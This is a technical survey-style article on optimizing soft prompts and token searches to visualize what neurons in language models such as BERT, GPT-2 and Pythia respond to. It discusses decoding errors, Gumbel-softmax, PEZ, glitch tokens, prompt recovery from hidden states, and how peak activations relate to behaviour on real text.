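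The soft prompts optimized for neurons 2000 to 2004 decoded to the same five strings ("called", "Item", "ura", "vec" and "eme") in blocks 1, 4 and 8 of the 7-billion-parameter model and in the first block of an untrained model. Training and depth probably affect what excites a neuron, so a much simpler explanation is the decoding error suspected earlier, which uses the index of the largest coordinate as the token id.

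Anyone with the tokenizer file can test this explanation in two ways. If it is right, the five strings should have the ids 2000 to 2004, in that order. The 7-billion-parameter model's vectors have only 4,096 coordinates, so no token decoded from it should have an id of 4,096 or higher, even though 87% of the vocabulary does. The match for neurons 0 to 2 makes a decoding artefact probable, but the other strings would have to pass these tests to confirm it.

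The same pattern seems to occur in the article's GPT-2 results. For three of the first four neurons, the embedding optimized by angle decoded to the vocabulary entry with the same number as the neuron: an exclamation mark for neuron 0, a quotation mark for neuron 1 and a dollar sign for neuron 3.

This weakens the article's comparison between gradient descent and exhaustive search. If the decoder was returning coordinate numbers, the mismatch between the two methods doesn't show how well a correct nearest-token projection would have done.

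The exhaustive search is still useful because it involves no decoding. Unlike the Llama strings, its results depended on the model's training. In the trained GPT-2, the best token for neuron 2 was "Peb" in blocks 1, 2, 4 and 8. In an untrained GPT-2, the best tokens changed from block to block, as expected if the activations were random.

The single tokens that most excited the first four neurons in block 4 were "ItemTracker", "watched", "Peb" and "(@". No decoder could find better ones, yet a person reading them would still have little idea what the neurons respond to.

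## Can constraints keep the optimization near real tokens?

Decoding comes at the end of a run, when the vectors are already far from every word. Several researchers have therefore tried to keep the vectors near real tokens during optimization. In a small network trained on image captions, one such method found word sequences that activated neurons more strongly than passages from a corpus did, but it was unreliable in BERT.

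### Why the image remedies don't carry over

Image researchers needed constraints too, because unconstrained optimization gave them pictures full of noise. *Feature Visualization* ranks their methods by how strongly they constrain the image, from no constraint, which produces adversarial examples, to the strictest, which only searches through existing photographs.

The mildest remedies target the noise directly, by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image slightly at every step. Both suppress fine repeating patterns, but they also weaken sharp edges, which may be part of what a neuron detects.

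One can also change the image slightly at random before each step. For most of its pictures, *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern therefore has to excite the neuron in many slightly different positions. A dog's ear can do this, but a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next usually can't.

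A stronger remedy is to train a separate generator on photographs and search only among the images it can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the neuron and which from the generator.

Smoothing has no obvious counterpart in text. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, but neighbouring words, such as "crowd" and "left" in "the crowd left", need not have similar embeddings. A penalty on differences between neighbouring vectors would favour repeating one word. Smoothing the numbers within a vector makes no sense either, because they have no useful order. Coordinate 225 is no more closely related to coordinate 226 than to coordinate 600.

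Small shifts don't work well for text either, because deleting or replacing one word can change what a sentence means, whereas a photograph looks the same after moving by one pixel. Adding zero-mean random noise to the vectors instead would leave a linear neuron's average activation unchanged, so the best vector would not change.

A language model can serve as a counterpart to the generator, because it can estimate how likely a text is. Thompson and colleagues use this estimate as a fluency score in their token search. However, a language model assigns probabilities only to tokens, so it can't score a vector that isn't a token. Even with real tokens, the benefit is uncertain. Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to a token search on 50 mostly difficult latents in Gemma 2 2B and found that larger penalties lowered the activation. In a separate test with a moderate penalty, three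 raters found the prompts no easier to interpret.

### Mixtures of tokens

For text, Poerner and colleagues put limits on the token weights in X, which can otherwise become very large or negative. The softmax function turns any list x of V numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

p_v = exp(x_v) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_V))

e = pM

Gradient ascent changes x, and the model receives e, a softmax-weighted average of token embeddings. This means e can't leave the convex hull of the token embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points.

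The limit should keep the vectors inside the broad cone that token embeddings occupy. If every token embedding has the same component along a common direction, averaging preserves that component and shrinks the parts in which the tokens differ. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.15 with each other, as the "sofa" example suggested for BERT. An equal mixture of 100 tokens then has a cosine of about 0.4 with each of them. This is much higher than the 0.124 that Baeumel and colleagues measured in BERT between the average freely optimized vector and its nearest token.

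Being equally close to 100 unrelated words doesn't make a vector readable, though. A mixture can stay among the words without resembling any particular one, so it matters whether the neuron prefers a mixture to a single token. For a linear neuron with weights w, it doesn't:

w · e = p₁(w · m₁) + … + p_V(w · m_V)

The mixture's activation is the weighted average of the tokens' activations, so it can't exceed the best token's activation. Putting all the weight on the best token is therefore optimal, and the softmax removes the entire advantage a free vector has over a token.

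Nonlinear layers can make a mixture of tokens activate a neuron more than any of those tokens does alone. Normalization is a simple example. Suppose A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the neuron adds the two coordinates. A, B and their equal mixture (0.5, 0.5) all give an activation of 1. But if the model first rescales its input to length 1, the mixture becomes (0.71, 0.71) and gives 1.41. With 100 tokens at right angles to each other, the equal mixture would give 10 times the activation of any single token.

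Mixtures may have a large advantage in BERT, which normalizes its input vectors. Decoding then picks the token with the largest weight, even if that weight is only 1%. Poerner and colleagues warn that the best weights for their own network may also be spread over many words, which makes the input unlike anything the network saw in training.

### Forcing a choice

To avoid such mixtures, Poerner and colleagues used a method called Gumbel-softmax. It adds a random number n_v to the logarithm of each weight, divides by a temperature τ and applies the softmax again:

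p′ = softmax((log p + n) / τ)

Each n_v equals −log(−log u), where u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The temperature starts high and gradually decreases, a process called annealing.

Lowering the temperature τ moves the mixture toward a single token. Without the noise, two tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at τ = 1 would have weights of 0.69 and 0.31 at τ = 0.5, and 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. At low temperatures, decoding at the end therefore changes very little.

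The noise is distributed so that each token has the largest weight in a share of the draws equal to its original weight p_v. The second token, with a weight of 0.4, leads in 40% of the draws. At low temperatures, the optimizer can test nearly pure versions of both tokens and shift weight towards the better one.

But the method can lose good tokens early. For a plain softmax mixture, the rate at which the activation changes with x_v is

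∂f/∂x_v = p_v(g · m_v − g · e)

where g is the gradient of f at the current mixture e. The part in brackets measures whether moving towards token v looks better than staying put. Multiplying by p_v means that a token with a weight of 0.0001 gains weight extremely slowly, however promising it looks. And it may not even look promising, since g describes the neuron's behaviour near the mixture, which can be very different from its response to the token alone. A token that falls behind early may therefore never recover, even if it would excite the neuron more than any other.

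### Success in a caption model

Poerner and colleagues tested these methods on a network with one table of word embeddings and two separate recurrent networks that read a caption one word at a time. One predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene the caption describes.

They compared five ways of finding a word sequence that strongly activates its target: searching the corpus, optimizing free vectors, optimizing free token weights, softmax mixtures and Gumbel-softmax. The targets were 160 randomly chosen neurons in the output layer, as well as groups of hidden neurons. In every case, they decoded the result into real words and measured the activation on those words.

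Only Gumbel-softmax outperformed the corpus search, and it did so for both networks and both kinds of target. The differences were far too large to be due to chance. Poerner and colleagues describe the other three optimization methods as not competitive. In the seven examples they print, the Gumbel-softmax sequence activates the neuron 16% to 43% more than the best corpus passage.

One of these neurons gives the score for "umbrella" as the next word. Gumbel-softmax produced "campbell lawn raincoat under an", with an activation of 17.54. The best corpus passage reached 13.28 and also ended in "under an". The word "umbrella" clearly fits after "under an", and "raincoat" is related to it, but "campbell" and "lawn" are hard to explain. A person who didn't know what the neuron does could still make a reasonable guess about it.

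The optimized sequences also showed patterns that the corpus passages did not. Sequences for the next-word network sometimes had grammatical words such as "under an" in the right place, while those for the visual network rarely contained any. The visual network therefore seems to ignore such words. Corpus passages can't show this, because real captions contain grammatical words whether or not the network uses them. The optimized sequence for the next word "race" also contained both horse and motorbike words, while the best corpus passage was only about horses.

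These results are the strongest evidence that constrained optimization can work on text. However, an output neuron of the next-word network is easy to interpret because it corresponds to a known word. For the groups of hidden neurons, Poerner and colleagues report activations but no example sequences. Gumbel-softmax also adds both random noise and a falling temperature, so their comparison doesn't show why it did better than the plain softmax.

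### Unreliable results in BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler tried Gumbel-softmax on BERT. They searched a large corpus for the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, and started each run from one of the top 10. Since the optimization could change the words freely, they expected it to find text that activated the neuron even more.

The optimization sometimes raised the neuron's activation. In one successful run, the activation rose 31%, from 0.0436 to 0.0570, although the sentence quickly became gibberish. But many runs ended with a lower activation than the starting sentence had. Changing a single word worked more often than changing the whole sentence, but still failed in some cases. When Bäuerle and Wexler also let the optimization change BERT's marker tokens, the method failed completely. They give no success rates, so it's unclear how rare the successful runs were.

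To see what went wrong, they looked at a run that changed only one word. They tested every token in the vocabulary at that position and found that "hands" activated the neuron most, but it had a very low weight during annealing. The candidates eventually narrowed to "##pile", "##gas" and "##gles" ("##" marks a piece that continues a word), none of which activated the neuron much.

One would expect this from the factor p_v in the gradient. Once "hands" had a low weight, its weight could hardly grow, and the falling temperature reduced it further. The tokens with high weights in the mixture were not among the most activating tokens, so they apparently worked only in combination. Bäuerle and Wexler describe the falling temperature but don't mention the random noise. With noise, "hands" would occasionally have had the largest share of the mixture, but only as often as its low weight allowed.

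In another example, the word "for" strongly excited one neuron, but the tokens with the most similar embeddings did not. None of the neighbours that Bäuerle and Wexler show was among the 30 most activating tokens. If a neuron responds to one exact embedding but not to nearby ones, the gradient elsewhere doesn't show where that embedding is. Any method that approaches tokens gradually has this problem, and a better annealing schedule wouldn't solve it.

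Bäuerle and Wexler suspect that the method failed because BERT is much more complex than the caption model. This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in their targets and starting points. A simple programming error is less likely, because the same method worked comparatively well when Bäuerle and Wexler used it to recover a sentence from the activations of an entire layer.

### Penalizing distance

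Instead of restricting the vectors to mixtures, one can leave them free and penalize their distance from the nearest token:

maximize f(E) − λ × (sum of squared distances to the nearest tokens)

The number λ determines how much activation the optimization will give up for closeness. A linear neuron shows why a good value is hard to find. Near a token m, the penalized objective is highest at

e = m + w/(2λ)

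If w has length 1, this point is 0.05 away from the token for λ = 10 and 5 away for λ = 0.1.

With a large λ, almost every token has its own peak. Gradient ascent climbs the nearest peak and stops, so the decoded token depends more on the starting point than on the neuron. For example, if "sofa" and "couch" had embeddings of length 1 and were each other's nearest neighbours, they would be about 0.81 apart, and any λ above about 1.2 would trap a run that starts at "sofa". The highest peak is at the most activating token, but gradient ascent can't reach it from another peak.

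With a small λ, the optimization can leave its starting token, but it can also move far from all tokens, into regions where the neuron may respond differently. Decoding then has the same problem as without a penalty. One could start with a small λ and increase it during the run, like lowering the temperature. The final token would then depend on which token was nearest when the penalty became strong.

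Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) made the best-known attempt to keep vectors close to tokens in this way, in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They looked for prompts that make GPT models produce a chosen next word, and didn't apply the method to hidden neurons. They used what they call a combination of "regularisation and explicit coercion", and report that this reliably produced the chosen word. Like image researchers, they sought inputs that maximize the target and didn't try to make them realistic.

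Their post became famous for some very odd tokens, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens by clustering the token embeddings, not through the optimization. To check whether the clusters were meaningful, they looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre. The same few strange tokens kept appearing, although they rarely belonged to those clusters. When the researchers asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat them, it often evaded the request, produced a different word or insulted the user.

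Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the vocabulary was built from web text that included log files and online shops, while the training text contained very little of this material. The model would then have learned almost nothing about these tokens.

The odd tokens are a problem for any method that uses the nearest token. The follow-up *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) lists distances from the average of all token embeddings. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only about 0.06 from this average, while a typical token is about 1.0 away. A token so close to the centre is fairly near to everything. When the researchers listed the nearest neighbours of a few ordinary tokens, the odd tokens appeared there too, and almost any other token gave similar lists, an effect statisticians call hubness.

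A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. GPT-J has 4,096 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so a random direction has a cosine of about 0.066 with the best-aligned ordinary token. For a vector at distance r from the average, in a direction unrelated to any word, the squared distance is about r² + 1 − 0.13r to that ordinary token and about r² + 0.004 to an odd token near the average. The ordinary token is nearer only if r is above 7.5. Below that, a penalty would pull the vector towards a token that the model has barely learned, and nearest-token projection would decode the vector to such a token.

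This estimate uses Euclidean distance, but the lists of neighbours used cosine, so switching to angles doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The problem also depends on the model. In GPT-2 XL, the odd tokens tend to be unusually far from the average, and the tokens nearest the average are common ones such as " It" and " That".

Restricting the search to real tokens doesn't exclude odd tokens either. In an exhaustive search, the token that activated one GPT-2 neuron most strongly was "ItemTracker", which is on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of candidate odd tokens. An input can therefore consist entirely of real tokens and still be unlike anything in the training text.

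### Taking gradients at real tokens

The constraints so far let the model run on vectors that aren't tokens. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this with a method they call PEZ. It keeps a free vector for each position, but the model only ever receives the nearest tokens. For a neuron, each step would be:

1. Replace every vector in E with the embedding of its nearest token, and call the result E′.
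2. Run the model on E′ and compute the gradient g of the activation there.
3. Change the free vectors: E ← E + ηg.

The nearest tokens at the end of optimization are the final prompt. The model has been running on real tokens throughout, so decoding doesn't change the input.

Earlier methods also projected the vectors to their nearest tokens after every step, but they continued from those tokens, so the search could get stuck. If token A is at 0 on a line, token B is at 1, and each step moves the vector 0.1 towards B, every projection returns the vector to A. PEZ keeps the free vector between steps, so after six steps it is at 0.6 and its nearest token is B. Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on networks whose weights can have only a few values, where keeping a continuous copy of the weights had worked better than rounding them after each step.

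They tested PEZ mainly on images. For each picture, they searched for the eight tokens that best matched it according to CLIP, a model that compares texts with images. An image generator then drew new pictures from those tokens, and another version of CLIP measured how similar they were to the original. On four sets of images, the average similarity was between 0.60 and 0.71. Soft prompts with eight vectors reached only 0.41 to 0.55, although the generator uses the same text encoder as the model used for the optimization.

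The prompts were a mixture of real words and gibberish, but the real words were often informative. For a picture of a campfire under the night sky, they included "milkyway" and "campfire". Longer prompts matched the picture better according to the model used in the optimization, but beyond 16 tokens the generated images did not improve. As with neurons, a prompt that scores higher on the objective isn't always a better description.

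An image is a more helpful target than a single neuron, because people can describe most pictures in words and CLIP learned from such descriptions, whereas a neuron may have no short description. PEZ also uses the gradient at one token to predict the effect of switching to another, which can be far away. The gradient stays the same until the nearest tokens change, so the free vectors move in a straight line until then. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) points out that they may leave the set of tokens. The next switch can then lower the activation as easily as raise it. That study therefore ran PEZ for 3,000 steps per image and kept the best prompt from any step.

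PEZ would have to maximize a sparse-autoencoder latent's value before the ReLU, because the gradient through the ReLU is zero when the latent is inactive on the starting tokens.

### Newer work

Researchers still use PEZ for images. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, adapts it as a baseline for finding prompts that help a model classify pictures. Research on neurons and features has moved away from such methods. *ContextBench* describes soft prompts and Gumbel-softmax as early approaches that had partial success on smaller language models. Neither its literature review nor the one by Cardoso and colleagues mentions a newer relaxation for neurons or features.

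Recent methods instead swap real tokens and measure the activation of each new prompt before accepting it, so they avoid decoding an optimized input into a string that may work less well. They use the gradient only to choose which swaps to try. Cardoso and colleagues found even this use of the gradient noisy. Among the swaps that raised the activation, those the gradient ranked highest were hardly more common than the rest, although they produced a disproportionate share of the total gain. When a latent responds to a single token, they compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack. Testing real tokens can at least identify that token when the search tries it, whereas optimizing a mixture of tokens may lose it, as happened with "hands".

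## When does the procedure recover recognizable words?

Optimized vectors decode to the right word most often when a researcher has used that word to build the target. Baeumel et al. did this with groups of BERT neurons, and Bäuerle and Wexler did it with a layer's activations on a known sentence. Newer studies recover whole prompts from a model's internal states. These studies all start from a text, whereas someone visualizing a neuron doesn't know which text to look for.

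### Groups of neurons chosen by a word

Baeumel and colleagues picked 100 target words, 80 at random from BERT's vocabulary and 20 by hand to make sure the set included common words. They ran BERT on each word alone and selected the k neurons that the word activated most. Then they optimized one free vector to maximize the mean activation of those k neurons, using the same settings as for single neurons, and checked whether the vector decoded to the target word.

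They ranked the neurons in two ways. Absolute ranking uses the activation itself, while relative ranking divides it by the highest activation any word produces in that neuron. Suppose a word gives one neuron an activation of 2 out of a possible 10, and another 0.9 out of a possible 1. Absolute ranking puts the first neuron higher, and relative ranking puts the second higher.

| Ranking | k | Target is the nearest word | Target is among the nearest 20 | Mean cosine to target | Optimized activation ÷ target word's activation |
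|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 10 | 1% | 3% | 0.015 | 7.9 |
| Absolute | 100 | 22% | 32% | 0.140 | 3.1 |
| Absolute | 250 | 36% | 59% | 0.198 | 2.3 |
| Absolute | 450 | 53% | 66% | 0.263 | 1.9 |
| Relative | 10 | 0% | 2% | 0.008 | 8.3 |
| Relative | 100 | 48% | 63% | 0.085 | 2.8 |
| Relative | 250 | 67% | 75% | 0.207 | 1.9 |
| Relative | 450 | 65% | 68% | 0.266 | 1.7 |

With relative ranking and 250 neurons, the vector decoded to the target word in 67% of cases, while a random guess among 30,522 tokens would almost never be right. Relative ranking may do better than absolute ranking because some neurons respond strongly to almost every word. Absolute ranking would put those neurons into most groups, even though they do little to distinguish one word from another.

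Even the successful vectors are not very close to their target words. If the failed cases had a cosine of about 0, the successful 67% averaged about 0.31, an angle of 72 degrees. But the target word is often clearly closer than other words. In one example that Baeumel and colleagues picked by hand, the vector for "crowd" had a cosine of 0.38 with "crowd", followed by "crowds" and "audience" at 0.23 and "audiences" at 0.19. For single neurons, the nearest words were mostly unrelated and had nearly equal cosines.

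The gap in activation between optimized vectors and words also shrank. With 450 neurons and relative ranking, the optimized vector excited the group 1.7 times as much as the target word did, compared with 33 times as much as the best word for single neurons. The gap shrank because the average activation from optimized vectors fell from 42.5 to 1.16, while the average from words fell only from 1.28 to 0.69. An optimized vector can follow one neuron's gradient exactly, but it can't follow the gradients of 450 neurons at once because they point in different directions.

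### Does success show that the neurons encode the word?

Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the neurons by the target word may seem circular. They wanted to find out whether the method can produce word-like inputs when it should, and roughly how many neurons together encode a word. The experiment is good evidence on the first question, because it shows that unconstrained gradient ascent can end near a word, but much weaker evidence on the second.

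To see why, suppose that BERT's 9,216 neurons were linear and that their weights were random directions with no special relation to any word. Some of them would still respond to "crowd" more than others by chance. If s is the average cosine between the selected neurons' weights and the word's embedding, the mean of their weights has a cosine with that embedding of about

s / √(s² + 1/k)

because the parts of the weights that have nothing to do with the word mostly cancel out. The 250 neurons that "crowd" excites most would have an s of about 0.08, which gives a cosine of 0.80. For k = 10, s would be about 0.12 and the cosine 0.36, still far above the 0.15 expected for the best unrelated token. So random neurons would give back the target word almost every time, even in groups of 10.

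BERT's neurons did worse than this, so the estimate casts doubt on two of the paper's conclusions. Neurons that encode nothing in particular would also allow a word to be recovered from 250 to 450 of them, so that result doesn't show that BERT encodes words in groups of that size. The failures at k = 10 may have occurred only because, with so few neurons, BERT's nonlinear layers let a free vector reach high activations away from the word's embedding. They therefore don't show that 10 neurons are too few to encode a word.

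Running the experiment on an untrained BERT would show how much of the success comes from the selection alone. One could also choose the groups without using a word, as Poerner et al. did by grouping neurons whose activations rose and fell together.

When the target was not the nearest word, the nearest words were often random and were mostly symbols. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that these groups did not encode their target words. But they also take the successes as evidence that the method detects a word whenever a group encodes it, so on this reading no failure could count against the method. The optimization may instead have stopped at a local peak far from the word. Repeating the failed runs from other random starts would help distinguish these explanations.

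### Reconstructing a sentence from a whole layer

Bäuerle and Wexler ran a sentence through BERT and saved one layer's activations. They then started from a random sentence of the same length and used Gumbel-softmax to change it until its activations came as close as possible to the saved ones. They repeated this for every layer with the same original sentence.

The procedure recovered most of the sentence from the early layers and less from later ones. It recovered some words from every layer. For others, it produced related words in some layers, such as "interests" for "duties" and "venues" for "sites". Seemingly random words replaced commas and the words "for" and "and" starting in quite early layers.

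Bäuerle and Wexler suggest that BERT processes details first and more general concepts later, so a later layer represents "sites" and "venues" in nearly the same way. They think the small words disappeared because they matter little to the meaning. Both ideas are plausible, but the optimization also has to work through more layers to match a later one, so it may have stopped too early. One could check this by running BERT on the sentence with "venues" and measuring how closely its activations match the saved ones. Bäuerle and Wexler don't report this measurement, and they say their results are not completely reproducible.

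### How many inputs fit the target?

The more activations a target fixes, the fewer inputs satisfy it. Fixing one neuron's activation gives one equation, which has a vast set of solutions. For a sentence with T tokens, fixing a whole layer's activations at every position gives T × 768 equations, as many as there are numbers in the sentence's embeddings. If the equations are independent, the solutions are generally isolated points, and the original sentence is one of them.

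This explains the reconstructions better than it explains the group experiment. The mean of 450 activations is a single number, so fixing it gives only one equation. A larger group helps because averaging moves the peak towards the word used to select the neurons. Fixing each of the 450 activations at the value that the word produces would narrow the set of possible inputs much further, but Baeumel and colleagues did not try this.

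The solution can also be hard to find, even when there are as many equations as unknowns. Suppose a layer turns the input (x, y) into (x, 0.001y), and the target is the output for (1, 1). Only (1, 1) matches the target exactly, but the output for (1, −4) is only 0.005 away. An optimizer that stops at a small error could therefore return an input far from the right one, and that input might decode to a different token.

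### Recovering prompts from hidden states

Research on privacy offers a stricter test. A hidden state is the vector a model computes at one position in one layer, and companies sometimes store or transmit hidden states instead of text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in models such as GPT-2, which read text from left to right, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at their last positions.

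For any two different prompts, the squared distance between those states is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some weights give the two prompts different states, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore give the prompts different states with probability 1, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that ordinary training doesn't make the states coincide. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no pair with the same state.

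Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the stored state, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. It uses the gradient only to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. PEZ, which runs the model on the nearest tokens but keeps free vectors between steps, failed completely.

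SIPIT tests real tokens throughout, so it provides little evidence about decoding a freely optimized vector. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) use a method much closer to the soft-prompt procedure. At each position, they first optimize a free vector until it reproduces GPT-2's last-layer state. They then run the model on up to C nearby tokens, in order of distance, and keep the first that reproduces the state, which may not be the nearest.

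With up to 1,000 steps and C = 2,000, the method recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. With up to 2,000 steps and C = 10,000, it recovered 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski mainly credit the larger number of candidates, but in a separate test, 2,000 steps with C = 2,000 recovered about 84%, so better optimization and more candidates both seem to help. Since 10,000 tokens are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, the method is close to trying every token in the hardest cases.

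Most of the errors involved common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that these tokens have very similar embeddings, so even a small error in the vector can make the wrong token the nearest one. This may be why Bäuerle and Wexler lost the commas, "for" and "and" so early. If so, their disappearance wouldn't show that they are unimportant to BERT. But the two studies used different models and methods.

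Other attempts at the same task failed. *Sentence Representation with Language Models*, a web article, optimized free vectors to match the output of GPT-2's first block. With an untrained block, the vectors often decoded to the original sentence, "The sky is blue." With a trained block, they decoded to gibberish, even though their output was closer to the target than the output of slightly perturbed real embeddings. This would be expected if large changes in the input barely affect the output, as in the example with 0.001y. The article also decodes with the pseudoinverse and doesn't test the resulting tokens, which probably worsens the results.

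Its continuation, *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*, tried to improve recovery by matching the outputs of three layers at once, but this didn't help. Later layers compute their outputs from the first layer's output, so an input that matches the first layer exactly also matches the others. The additional equations therefore rule out no further exact solutions, and the result doesn't contradict the rule that fixing more activations leaves fewer inputs. The code printed in the article also appears to run the first block three times instead of three different blocks.

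Restricting the vocabulary helped. When the decoder was limited to the words of the original sentence, it recovered that sentence from a trained block. But with about a dozen words available, it returned "day or day blue or".

Recovery becomes much harder when only the last position's state is available. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained a second network to reconstruct texts of up to 512 tokens from this one vector. When the vector came from a small transformer trained to predict text, the network recovered about 5% of the tokens, hardly more than when it came from an untrained transformer. In theory the vector should still be unique to its text, so a text can be practically impossible to recover even when it is the only one that matches the vector.

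### Why a known text is a special case

A target taken from a real text always has a solution made of real tokens, but most targets have none. A model can produce only as many hidden states as there are prompts, and *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a steering vector to a hidden state almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces. Akar's soft prompts, which failed when decoded into tokens, had a target of this kind. Similarly, if an unconstrained vector activates a BERT neuron more strongly than the best word does, no single word can match that activation.

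The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers only prompts made of real tokens, not free vectors. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) stresses that results of this kind depend on the number of possible prompts being finite. Two free vectors can therefore produce the same hidden state even if no two real-token prompts do.

One can also check whether the recovery worked without seeing the original text. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests, correctly recovered prompts reproduced the stored states almost perfectly, while the accumulated error for prompts with a wrong token was about ten billion times larger. But when maximizing a neuron, nobody knows in advance how high the activation can go on real tokens, so a decoded string with an activation of 3 could be the best possible or a poor one.

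Part of the method could still be useful for neurons. At each position, one could run the model on the 2,000 nearest tokens and keep the one that gives the highest activation, instead of accepting the nearest. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, the activation would be at least as high as with the nearest token, though the resulting prompt might not be the best one.

Recovering a prompt shows how much information about the text a layer retains, but not what excites one of its neurons. For example, one could take the corpus passage that excites a neuron most and recover it perfectly from the layer's activations. This would not show which words in the passage excited the neuron.

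## What does an optimized input show about the neuron on real text?

An optimized input shows how strongly a neuron can respond and may suggest what the neuron responds to in ordinary sentences. It can't confirm this, because neurons with the same peak response can behave quite differently on text. There are therefore two very different explanations for why optimized vectors excite BERT's neurons much more than words do.

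### Two readings of the gap in BERT

Baeumel and colleagues call their unconstrained optimized inputs "maximally faithful interpretations" of the neurons, meaning that the inputs capture what the neurons encode. The best single word produces only about 3% as much activation as an optimized vector, so in their view a word leaves out nearly everything that matters about the neuron.

In the same discussion, they acknowledge that the vectors may instead be adversarial inputs. In that case, the high activations could be accidents in a region of embedding space that BERT's training didn't cover.

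Whether to pull the optimized vector towards words depends on which reading is right. Doing so makes the picture of the neuron worse if the unconstrained vector is the most faithful picture, but better if that vector is adversarial. Baeumel and colleagues recommend doing this, and mention first experiments in which it brought the vectors closer to words. Their recommendation is hard to reconcile with calling the unconstrained vectors maximally faithful.

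The dispute is over what "encodes" means. It could refer to the input that produces the neuron's largest response over all possible vectors. The optimized vector is then the right answer almost by construction, and it lets a researcher predict the neuron's response to that vector or one very close to it. "Encodes" could also refer to how the neuron responds over the text the model processes. Describing that lets a researcher predict which sentences will activate the neuron, but not how it responds to free vectors.

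The 3% figure applies to the first definition and is of little use for judging the second. Two neurons could both reach 42.5 on a free vector and 1.28 on their best word, "umbrella". One might give 0 for every other word, while the other gives values scattered without pattern between 0 and 1.28 across the whole vocabulary. Words reach 3% of the maximum in both cases, but only the first neuron is a good detector of "umbrella". Telling them apart requires their activations on the rest of the vocabulary, which the optimized vector doesn't provide.

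However, a neuron may reach activations in a sentence that no word produces alone, and a free vector might imitate the effect of a whole phrase. Recording each neuron's highest activation on a large corpus would show how much of the gap remains. Baeumel and colleagues leave longer inputs to future work.

### Different neurons can share a peak

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, study how well someone can predict a function f at other inputs if they know where its maximum and minimum are and its values there. Always guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that if all else one knows about f is that it is a neural network, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, and no rule is guaranteed to tell whether f is closer to its maximum or its minimum at a given input.

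Even linear functions can be impossible to tell apart in this way. Take two inputs x and y that each lie between 0 and 1, and compare

f = 0.9x + 0.1y

g = 0.1x + 0.9y

The functions f and g both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but at (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

Soft prompts avoid this problem if the vector's length is fixed, because the vector that most activates a linear neuron then points along the neuron's weights. That alignment is not guaranteed in BERT, because its layers are nonlinear. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that another function with the same peak always exists, but not that training is likely to produce one.

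Geirhos and colleagues, however, built such functions in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They altered a layer so that all 512 of its units had nearly identical visualizations, while the network's accuracy on real photographs did not change. They gave each unit an extra part that stays at zero until the activation exceeds anything natural images produce. Optimized images usually push the activation well beyond that level, so the extra part dominates the visualization. BERT's neurons could behave similarly, because whatever a neuron does at activations between 1.28 and 42.5 has no effect on its response to single words.

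Geirhos and colleagues also tested GoogLeNet, a network that had not been tampered with. They optimized images for its output units, each of which represents a known class. They then fed the images back in and compared the activations in every layer with those from real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimized images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. So the network processes an optimized image of a cat largely differently from a photograph of a cat, even though both activate the "cat" output.

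One could run the same check on BERT, starting with the groups of neurons that Baeumel and colleagues selected using a word. For these groups, as for image classes, the intended answer is known. For the "crowd" group, one would compare the optimized vector's activations in each layer with those of "crowd", close synonyms and unrelated words. If the vector resembled "crowd" only at the selected neurons, the high activation it produces there would be a poor guide to how BERT processes the word.

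### Three gaps between a soft prompt and ordinary text

Three separate gaps lie between an optimized vector and a neuron's everyday behaviour, and closing one doesn't close the others.

| Gap | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Some vectors are not tokens | The best free vectors and the best string of real tokens |
| Some token strings are not language | The best token string and the best passage that someone might write |
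| Peak responses are not typical responses | What the neuron responds to at its highest activations and at lower ones |

The measurements in BERT concern the gap between vectors and tokens. Thompson and colleagues avoided that gap by searching over real tokens with a method they call Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), so their results are useful for studying the other two gaps. They ran this search 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B (L10.N5) and compared the resulting 12-token prompts with the 64 most activating passages among 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection.

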